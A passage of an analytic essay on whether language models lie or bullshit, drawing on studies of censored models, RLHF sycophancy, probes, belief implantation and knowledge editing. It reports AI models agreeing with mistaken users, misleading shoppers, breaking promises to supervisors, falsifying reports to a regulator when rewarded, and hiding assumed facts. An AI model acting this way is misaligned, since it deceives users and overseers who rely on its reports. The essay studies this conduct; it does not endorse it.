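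Probes gave weaker results. On Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 86% of the untruthful responses but also flagged 43% of the truthful ones. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it caught 69% and flagged only 3%. Casademunt and colleagues think these results add to the evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true. However, they trained the probes on true sentences, pairing each sentence after an instruction to give accurate information with the same sentence after an instruction to give false information. The probes may therefore detect something like an expectation of falsehood, which a censored model would plausibly have but which isn't quite the same as encoding that a particular claim is false.

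By Hofweber's standard, these models could have beliefs if their developers also rewarded truthful answers on ordinary subjects. They less clearly meet the standard on censored subjects, where the developers rewarded answers that followed the official line. But this training seems to have affected the models' outputs more than their internal states. If truth is the standard for a model's states about history in general, there is no obvious reason to exempt its states about 1989.

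### Do these models lie?

None of these models makes a selfless assertion when it gives a false answer of this kind. Lackey's evidence condition requires the speaker to see that the evidence supports what she says, and here it supports the opposite. The basing condition also fails, because the model gives the answer as a result of training that rewarded it regardless of the evidence. A censored model doesn't give the official account in every setting, which counts against the objection that the training examples are themselves evidence, as testimony is for a person. If the examples had convinced the model, one would expect it to give the same account everywhere.

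Bob's rule sometimes produces the right answer by accident. The evidence then supports the model's answer, but a model that merely checks for the word "not" doesn't base its answer on that evidence. The model is like a person who says "Tom's at the bar" to get rid of someone. These cases also fail the non-belief condition, because the model's activations encode the answer it gives.

The model trained to assume that its user is a woman says it has no information about the user's gender. This is literally true, because training gave it the assumption without any evidence about the user. If the model said this because it recognised that the assumption was groundless, it would be close to a selfless speaker. But the only reason it gives in its written reasoning for denying the assumption is that it should keep the assumption secret.

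Whether any of these answers is a lie depends on belief, assertion and intention. The evidence of disbelief is strongest for the censored models, because they state the suppressed facts in other settings and can classify their own false answers as false. They also speak in their own voice to people who want information, so if any chatbot makes assertions, these do. If they do, and if quasi-beliefs count as beliefs, their false answers would be lies under most non-deceptionist definitions, which don't require an intent to deceive. Their refusals would not be lies, and neither would answers that omit important facts but say nothing false.

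Deceptionist definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive, and the evidence for one is mixed. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports that training medium-sized models on their own false but plausible reasoning usually had nearly the same effects on their later behaviour as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what the models encoded led to little dishonesty on unrelated matters. So a model can learn particular falsehoods without becoming generally deceptive. That doesn't rule out lying, since an otherwise honest person can intend to deceive someone on a single occasion.

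Qwen3-VL-8B's confessions are more direct evidence against an intention to conceal. Asked whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased, it said yes for 21% of its untruthful responses and 52% of its truthful ones. A speaker trying to hide her falsehoods would have no reason to disown more of her true statements than her false ones. Yet the same model flagged 96% of the untruthful responses when the researchers presented them as another model's work. It seems to have had the information it needed to confess but not to have used it when asked about its own responses.

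The models with secrets about gender come closer to having such an intention, because they write that they should deny what they assume and then deny it. If this written reasoning expresses an aim that guides the answer, it would satisfy Lackey's definition, which requires only an aim to conceal. But the researchers trained the models on this kind of reasoning as well as on the denials, so the models might also be reciting the sentence about keeping the secret. Researchers could test this by deleting or reversing that sentence before the model answers and checking whether it still denies knowing.

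## Models trained to win approval

Censored models give false answers because their developers want them to. Developers can also cause false answers by accident, when they train a model to give answers that people like. For example, if a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a rater who believes this too, or who likes agreeable answers, may favour an answer that agrees, without meaning to teach the model something false.

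### From ratings to answers

Training on human ratings usually has three steps. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot to give high-scoring answers more often, without straying too far from how it answered before.

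*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in the ideal case, the last step multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers push for high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot at first agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After training, the chatbot agrees 39% of the time if β is 1 and 76% if β is 5. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, a β of 5 would have cut agreement to 5%.

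The reward model scores only the text, so the chatbot can learn to agree with a user who names the wrong capital of Australia just by changing how it turns its activations into words. Those activations can still encode that the capital is Canberra.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often works this way. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) took the pattern that marks true statements in a pretrained Llama model and used it to flip the true-or-false answers of the fine-tuned versions. It worked about as well as patterns from those versions themselves. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the answers of six pretrained models and their fine-tuned versions. Probes did well at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' answers did not, and fine-tuning made the answers worse on average. Probes could also tell true negated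 statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several pretrained models did not reflect this information until fine-tuning corrected them. Fine-tuning can therefore widen or close the gap between activations and answers.

These findings leave open whether training changes the activations. Researchers often fit a new probe after training, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that such a probe can stay accurate even when the pattern it reads has shifted. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through 2,400 steps of training on code. The model's score on a recall test fell from 59% to 51% while the accuracy of new probes showed no trend, but the paper warns that the encoded information may still have changed.

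Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. They suggest that raters may favour agreement because they find it supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

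### A shop assistant that says yes

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how this kind of training changes a model's claims and beliefs. They tested two Llama models from an earlier project, *RLHS* (2025), before and after training for user satisfaction. Each model played an assistant in an online shop. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with an OLED screen, but could see only the prices, while the assistant also had a list of features. They wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios: the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or listed without that information. The table shows how often the newer model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

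| What the list says | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant also became better at misleading customers without saying anything false. One customer asked for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained assistant recommended a $268 model, saying it "may meet your requirement", although the list did not specify that model's filter and a $302 model certainly had a HEPA filter.

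To find out what the assistant believed, the researchers asked it separately whether the product had the feature, with 1 for yes and 2 for no, and took the probability it gave to answering yes. They then calculated a *Bullshit Index*, which measures how little the assistant's claims depend on these beliefs:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Index = 1 − |*r*|

*M*₁ is the average belief about products that the assistant says have the feature, and *M*₀ is the average for those it says lack it. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of claims that are positive. If the assistant gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of having the feature, its index depends on what it tells customers about them.

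| Claims about the four products, in order | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | undefined | undefined |

Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues say that the models had mainly stopped reporting the features faithfully, rather than become confused about them. They support this with a graph in which positive claims rose most where belief was low, but they give no separate number for how much the beliefs changed.

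The study measures belief from the model's answers rather than its activations, so it shows a conflict between two of the model's outputs, not between its output and what it encodes. Training for approval could also have changed the answers to the belief question, in which case the index would understate the gap. Still, if an assistant tells a customer that a television has an OLED screen and then denies this when asked directly, that is behavioural evidence of a quasi-belief. The belief question also has no "I don't know" option, which is the right answer whenever the list does not specify the feature.

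### Liars and bullshitters

The index takes its name from a 1986 essay by Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth to lead people away from it. His bullshitter wants to make an impression and does not care whether what he says is true, so it may well be true. He hides the fact that he isn't trying to report the truth.

Liang and colleagues propose to tell lies from bullshit by the sign of *r*, the correlation between a speaker's beliefs and claims, with a value near −1 indicating lies. But this would identify only a liar who reverses his beliefs, such as a dinner guest who calls bad soup good and good soup bad. An ordinary polite liar calls all soup good, sincerely when he likes it and falsely when he doesn't. A bullshitter who calls every soup good before tasting it makes the same claims, so no correlation between beliefs and claims can separate the two. The index can also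 rise when a speaker is merely too ready to say yes, even though his claims still follow the order of his beliefs, as in the fourth row of the table above.

The researchers also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o in other scenarios. These figures are hard to interpret because every scenario contained bad news, so the models' beliefs may have varied too little to correlate with anything. The figures also don't match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indexes of 0.52 and 0.87 by the formula.

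The shop assistant best fits Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter when the list does not specify the feature. It has no truth to hide, yet it claims that the product has the feature 84.5% of the time. When the list shows that the product lacks the feature, the assistant could be either lying or bullshitting. It is not completely indifferent to the truth, because it still claims the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product has it than when it doesn't. Before training, the difference was 76 points.

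### Agreement with a mistaken user, layer by layer

A polite liar and a bullshitter can say the same words, so researchers have looked at what happens inside a model when it agrees with a mistake. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's remark, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always favoured a wrong answer. The models chose the user's answer 64% of the time on average. The researchers then worked out which answer Llama-3.1-8B would have given if it had stopped at each of its layers. In the first ten layers, it favoured neither the right answer nor the user's. Without the remark, a preference for the right answer grew from about layer 16. With the remark, the user's answer became dominant at about layer 19, and a strong preference for the right answer never formed.

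This is evidence against the idea, which the paper's title might suggest, that the model first settles on the truth and then covers it up. But it shows only which answer the model was leaning towards, and the activations could still have carried the information that the user was wrong.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that language models carry internal evidence that a user is wrong even when they agree with the user. The study examines attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, in twelve models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, many of the heads that respond most to an isolated false statement also respond most to a user's mistake. In the small model Gemma-2-2B, switching off these shared heads raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, but accuracy in judging separate statements rose only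 from 69% to 70%.

Pandey concludes that these models register the error and agree anyway. That sounds like lying, although Pandey uses the word only for a mechanism, not an intention. However, the model agreed more when the heads were switched off, so the heads work against agreement. If the model were using its information about the error to hide the truth, switching them off should have disrupted the deception. The model is more like a guest who dislikes the soup, almost says so and then gives in. The guest says what he disbelieves, so he lies by most non-deceptionist definitions, but he is neither Frankfurt's liar, who tracks the truth in order to hide it, nor his bullshitter, who is indifferent to it.

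It is also uncertain whether the model registers the user's error when it gives in. Pandey compared average activations for mistaken users with those for correct ones, regardless of how the model replied. Gemma-2-2B normally resisted mistaken users 72% of the time, so its averages may mostly reflect those cases. A better test would compare replies in which the model gave in with replies in which it resisted. If the error signal were just as strong when the model gave in, that would support the comparison with a liar. If the model gave in mainly when the signal was weak or absent, it would look more like someone who was unsure and went along with the user.

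Later training seems to change how much the signal affects the model's answers more than whether the signal exists. Meta trained Llama-3.3-70B from the same pretrained model as Llama-3.1-70B, and agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% to 3.5%. Yet the two tasks still shared 51 of the 72 most important heads, compared with 57 in Llama-3.1-70B. The problem can also arise without training on ratings. Pythia, OPT and Falcon, three of the models that Wang and his co-authors tested, had only been through pretraining, and they agreed with mistaken users more than half the time.

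Users also want agreement on matters of opinion, where there may be no error for the model to detect. Pandey found that agreeing with opinions used many of the same attention heads as agreeing with factual errors, but with a different pattern of activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found the two kinds of agreement more distinct in a Llama model than in a Gemma model. A chatbot that tells every user their politics are sensible may have no contrary view to hide, in which case "bullshitter" describes it better than "liar".

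### Approval or evidence?

A model that gives whatever answer wins approval does not make selfless assertions, whether it is more like a liar or a bullshitter. Even when its answer is true and well supported, it fails Lackey's basing condition, since approval, rather than the evidence, explains the answer.

If a model treats the user's opinion as evidence, it should trust an expert more than a beginner. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 49% of the wrong answers from users who called themselves beginners and 46% of those from users who called themselves experts. When the opinion came from a third person, it agreed with 24% of beginners' answers and 35% of experts'. Llama therefore seems able to give an expert's opinion more weight, although Wang and colleagues infer that models do not register expertise. Since it doesn't give the opinion more weight when the expert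 is the user, its agreement with users is hard to explain as trust in their testimony.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested more directly whether approval explains what a model does. The approval came from a *grader*, an automated program that scores a model's work, rather than from human raters. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for a coding task.

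The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both copies of each version faced the same task with the same facts, so the difference must come from what they had learned about the grader and the leadership. A broken promise is not a false assertion, but Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

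A model like this has a motive like a bullshitter's, because it is honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. But it has to keep track of the real figures to falsify a report, so what it writes may still be a lie. Frankfurt's distinction concerns a speaker's attitude to the truth in general, whereas most definitions of lying concern what the speaker believes about a particular statement.

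Someone could reply that approval is often evidence of truth. Raters frequently prefer an answer because it is true, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured the correction on most questions. So a model that learns what raters approve of also learns something about what is true.

Raters' approval reveals more or less about the truth depending on what they can see. The customer who wants an OLED screen doesn't find out that the assistant was wrong until the television arrives. *RLHS* reports that models served users better when trained on ratings from evaluators who had seen a simulation of what would happen next than when trained on immediate reactions. But better-informed ratings alone do not make an assertion selfless. If a model follows its raters even when they are wrong, it is not basing its answers on the evidence when they are right. The same is true of Mrs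 Smith if she would teach whatever her school required.

The reply is more convincing if approval teaches the model to consult the evidence. A student praised for checking sources may keep checking them when nobody is watching, so that her conclusions rest on the sources rather than the praise. A model could learn the same habit from ratings, and its answers might then meet the basing condition. Good behaviour alone cannot show that it has, because a model that follows the grader acts like one that follows the evidence as long as the grader rewards the truth. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that it was being graded on honesty. The shop assistant did not learn to consult the evidence. Training made it right more often about products that had the feature, but only because it said yes more often regardless of what was on the list.

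## Models trained on answers better supported than what they encode

Developers also fine-tune models to replace outdated claims with better-supported ones. If the training changes a model's answers but leaves the old claim encoded in its activations, the model is much closer to Stella's position than a censored model or a flattering shop assistant is, because the evidence supports the answers it gives.

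### A correction about aspirin

For decades, many doctors advised healthy older people to take low-dose aspirin daily to prevent a first heart attack. Large trials published in 2018 found little benefit and more serious bleeding, and doctors now generally advise healthy older people not to start. Suppose a model's pretraining text contains far more pages with the old advice than the new, and its developers then fine-tune it to answer that daily aspirin does healthy 70-year-olds more harm than good. The numbers in this table are invented.

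| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's estimate that aspirin "does more good than harm" is true | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that the model answers "more harm than good" | 10% | 97% |

Real models carry outdated medical claims. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 questions whose answers had changed, and the models did better on the older answers. But *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models were only 25% to 54% as accurate about historical guidelines as about current ones. Developers would have to check which of a particular model's claims are outdated.

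A model can also encode the old claim and the new one together. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four pretrained models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as one chief executive replacing another. In 4% to 10% of the changes where a model could produce the newer name, it preferred the old name when the question had no date and the new name when it did. This is the reverse of the aspirin case, since the model prefers the outdated answer although it also encodes the newer fact. A researcher who finds a high probe reading for the old claim would therefore also have to check that the probe marks the corrected claim as false.

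The probe might also detect that people once believed the old claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares false claims that people of a past era believed with other false claims, and a probe for the aspirin model would need a similar check.

### Does training change more than the words?

The kind of training affects how much of the old claim remains in the model. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of getting a Llama model to accept 24 false claims, ranging from plausible stories about recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. The three methods were a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the model's weights that replaced one association with another, and fine-tuning on 40,000 machine-written documents that presupposed the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

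Prompted models used the false claims in their work but often dropped them when another model argued back. Edited models rarely applied the claims to related tasks. Models trained on documents applied and defended the claims, except for some of the least plausible ones. One model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

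Slocum and colleagues then trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge and counted how often a probe marked the false claim as true and the real fact as false. By this measure, both prompting and documents succeeded with most claims, again except the least plausible. But the prompted models stopped asserting the claims under pressure, so a prompt can change a probe's reading without making the model assert the claim reliably.

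The results differed in a stricter test, in which the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to separate false from true, testing each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe can pick out a claim even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. For instance, the machine-written documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have been detecting that difference.

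If training on documents works as well for corrections as it did for plausible falsehoods, the aspirin model will encode the new advice as true. Its answer will then match what it encodes, so the answer won't be selfless. For the answer to be selfless, training has to change it while the model still encodes the old claim as true.

Later work partly supports the view that training on documents changes more than what a model says. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated a model's middle-layer activations into the words they pointed towards and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were common when the original model processed an answer that relied on a false claim in its prompt. They were rare in a model trained on documents about that claim, except when it processed other falsehoods.

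In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that presented *reward hacking*, which means getting credit for a task by cheating on its tests, as acceptable. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But when it later learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and did so more than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. They conclude that such documents can add new associations but do not easily override old ones. This would limit their use for correcting a model, because a correction has to override an old association.

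Direct edits are more likely to leave the old claim in place. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used two editing methods to make models say, for example, that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They then switched off between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited weights in a layer. This restored the models' preference for the original fact in 68% to 82% of the edits they had not used to choose the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that carefully written prompts alone can bring the original answer back.

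Ordinary fine-tuning may also change a model's answers well before it changes what the model encodes. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), small models learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that used only some of its rules. They soon stopped producing text that used the missing rules, but they could still interpret such text for far longer, sometimes through orders of magnitude more training. A bilingual model fine-tuned on one language showed a similar delay. The experiment explains how a leftover representation could arise, but a model can understand a sentence without believing it, so the experiment doesn't show that the representation would mark the old advice about aspirin as true.

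### What false claims can show about corrections

The claims that these researchers taught were nearly all false, whereas the correction about aspirin is true. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, argue that an update contradicting a model's prior knowledge looks the same to the model whether the update is true or false. That seems right if the model has no other relevant information. But a true correction usually fits the rest of the pretraining text, such as the trial reports and what doctors know about bleeding, while a falsehood conflicts with more of that text the further one traces its consequences. Experiments with falsehoods may therefore underestimate how easily training can replace an outdated claim. Surprising corrections could still be hard to teach, since Slocum and colleagues found that documents taught a claim more effectively when the original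 model had assigned it a higher probability.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also took 12 facts that a Qwen model strongly accepted and trained the model on false versions of them in two ways. In one set of training answers, the writer followed an instruction to assert the false claim and never admit it was false. The other set came from a coherent story in which the claim was true. Both kinds of training made the model state the false claim, but after the story-based training, most versions of the model also encoded it as more true than the fact.

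Among models trained on the instructed answers, those that still encoded the truth most strongly gave the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. The story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This suggests that a model trained to contradict what it encodes may learn something more general, perhaps that it is the kind of speaker who says false things. One would not expect Stella, who teaches evolution out of respect for the evidence, to generalize in this way. The experiment did not test whether true corrections have the same side effect, because its true statements were only controls that repeated what the model already accepted.

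*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports the nearest experiment on real corrections. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" in place of the true ones, then trained it on the truth. Afterwards, the model preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But in a game where a fixed rule used the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards, the rule picked correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. With a model that had the same correction but no earlier false training, it picked correctly 88.4% of the time.

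The corrected answer therefore had little connection with the model's other answers about the same fact. But only 25 of 825 games ended on the false capital, so the earlier training seems to have left the model without a consistent answer rather than with a lasting preference for Berlin. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, with game accuracy at 82.7% after the correction.

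In another study of training on correct answers, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data to teach it to tell human from AI writing. The model's answers improved on newspapers and textbooks but became worse than chance on chat messages. Probes on the texts themselves could already separate human from AI writing, and their results changed little. The training therefore brought some answers into line with the truth the model already encoded, which is the opposite of the aspirin case.

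No published experiment appears to show a model giving a true, corrected answer while a probe still classifies the outdated claim as true, let alone giving that answer because of the evidence. The aspirin model is still hypothetical, though none of these results rules it out.

### Is the old claim there for non-evidential reasons?

Even if the old claim does survive, Lackey's non-belief condition also requires that the speaker's failure to believe have nothing to do with the evidence. The aspirin model learned the old advice from text that reported respectable trials, so it may seem less like Stella than like a chemist who doubts a new result because of her earlier data.

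But what sustains a belief can differ from what produced it. Suppose a doctor learned the old advice in 1995. She has read the 2018 trials and accepts that they are better evidence, but she still can't help feeling that aspirin protects her healthy patients. Her original evidence was good, but she knows it no longer justifies the feeling, which habit now sustains. The model may likewise still encode the old claim only because fine-tuning stopped once its answers had changed, which has nothing to do with evidence about aspirin. One could object that this is a cause and not a *reason*, but Sebastian's grief is also just a cause of his doubt about vaccines, and Lackey counts it as a reason.

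This argument works only if the model has the newer evidence. If its pretraining text ended in 2017, the old claim fits all of that text, and the model's evidence explains why it doesn't believe the correction. The explanation is less clear when the old claim was repeated often. A thousand web pages that copy one leaflet add little to the leaflet's evidence, but they may greatly strengthen the claim in the model. The model would then encode the claim partly because of the evidence and partly because of the copying.

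### Does the model register the better evidence?

A truth probe cannot settle this question, just as knowing what Stella believes would not show that she recognises the evidence for evolution.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models to detect whether a fact, such as who coaches a football team, had changed since the model's training. The probes ranked changed facts above unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95, and the signal they found was almost unrelated to the signals for correctness and uncertainty. It usually had too little effect to change the model's answer. Since a model can't have read about events after its training, the probes may have picked up an expectation, for instance that a long-serving coach has probably left by now. Such an expectation would give the model a reason to doubt the old answer without giving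 it evidence for any particular new one.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models updated guidelines and checked whether their responses recognised the revision and fully adopted it. Qwen3-4B recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully adopted it in only 58.5%. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20 percentage points between the two rates. Models can therefore meet something like the evidence condition and still give advice that does not fully reflect the evidence.

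### Three models with the same answer

Three models could give the corrected answer about aspirin, with the same probe reading beforehand, for quite different reasons.

A *drilled* model read about the 2018 trials in pretraining, but it answers "more harm than good" only because its developers rewarded that sentence thousands of times. Even if it encodes that the trials favour the correction, the trials play no part in its answer, so it fails the basing condition, like the person who says "Tom's at the bar" to get rid of someone. Such a model might also fail to use what it recites, for example by putting aspirin on a healthy 70-year-old's list of medicines. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models use a new fact better after training on varied examples than after strict repetition.

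A *weighing* model writes out its reasoning. It begins with the old advice, recalls the trials, compares the bleeding with the heart attacks prevented and concludes that aspirin does more harm. If this reasoning produces the answer, the model meets the basing condition. But the reasoning may change what the model encodes. Suppose the probe gives the old claim a probability of 80% before the reasoning starts. If the probability has fallen to 15% when the model answers, the model now asserts what it encodes. If it is still near 80%, the model asserts its conclusion against what it encodes, like Martin when he tells his friend that the defendant is innocent.

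An *uninformed* model finished pretraining before 2018. Its developers have read the trials, but they train it on the corrected answer without showing it the evidence. It therefore fails the evidence condition and is more like Rupert's son, who only relays his father's instructions.

Training by well-informed developers could be seen as a form of testimony, like a teacher's lesson, though a pupil has some sense of which teachers to trust and a model may not. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to make the people and institutions in them look more or less credible, they found no strong effect on what the models accepted. Their models seem to have responded more to how consistently the documents stated a claim than to who stated it.

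Martin's prejudice has a rough counterpart in existing models. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that safety-trained models suppress stereotypes on tasks that look like tests for bias but still express them on others. On sentence completion, their average score was 0.815, where 0.5 would be unbiased. Martin suspects his own feelings whenever guilt is in question, whereas these models suppress stereotypes mainly when the format is familiar, which suggests that drilling is the common case. Training can also change what a model encodes about race. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) found that after such training, Llama models were less likely to represent "black" and "white" as racial terms when the context was ambiguous.

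### Changing the evidence

Researchers could distinguish a model drilled on an answer from one that weighs the evidence by changing the evidence and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Telling the model that the 2018 trials were fabricated is an inconclusive test, because a model that then recommends aspirin might only be falling back on the old claim that it still encodes. It would help to also present evidence for a third answer, such as large new trials in which the benefits and harms cancel out, because neither the old text nor the drilling favours that answer. Attributing the same conclusion to a weak source, such as one man's anecdote, would identify a model that repeats whatever its prompt contains. The table shows what each kind of model should say about aspirin.

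| What the prompt adds | Model that follows the evidence | Drilled model | Model that repeats its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | more harm | more harm | more harm |
| The 2018 trials were fabricated | unsure, or more good | more harm | unsure, or more good |
| Large new trials find no difference | no difference | more harm | no difference |
| One man's anecdote suggests no difference | more harm | more harm | no difference |

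Passing this test shows that a model would respond to new evidence, but it doesn't quite establish that evidence produced its present answer. The uninformed model could also pass if it is good at weighing trials when shown them. To address this, researchers could drill two copies of a model on the corrected answer the same number of times, but vary the evidence during training so that one copy reads about careful trials and the other about botched ones. If both copies then gave the answer equally often, the drilling would be the more likely explanation. Højmark and colleagues used a similar design when they taught copies of o3 different things about the grader.

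A test of whether a model changes its answers when the evidence changes would have to stay out of the model's training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for using a false claim from its prompt without mentioning that the claim came from there, and they warn that this makes their behavioural measure of belief harder to trust. Rewarding a model for changing its answers with the evidence might likewise only teach it to look responsive.

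Researchers would also need to read the probe each time they changed the evidence. If its reading changed along with the answer, the model would be updating what it encodes, as an open-minded doctor updates her beliefs. If the answer followed the trials while the probe still marked the old advice as true, that would point to selfless assertion.
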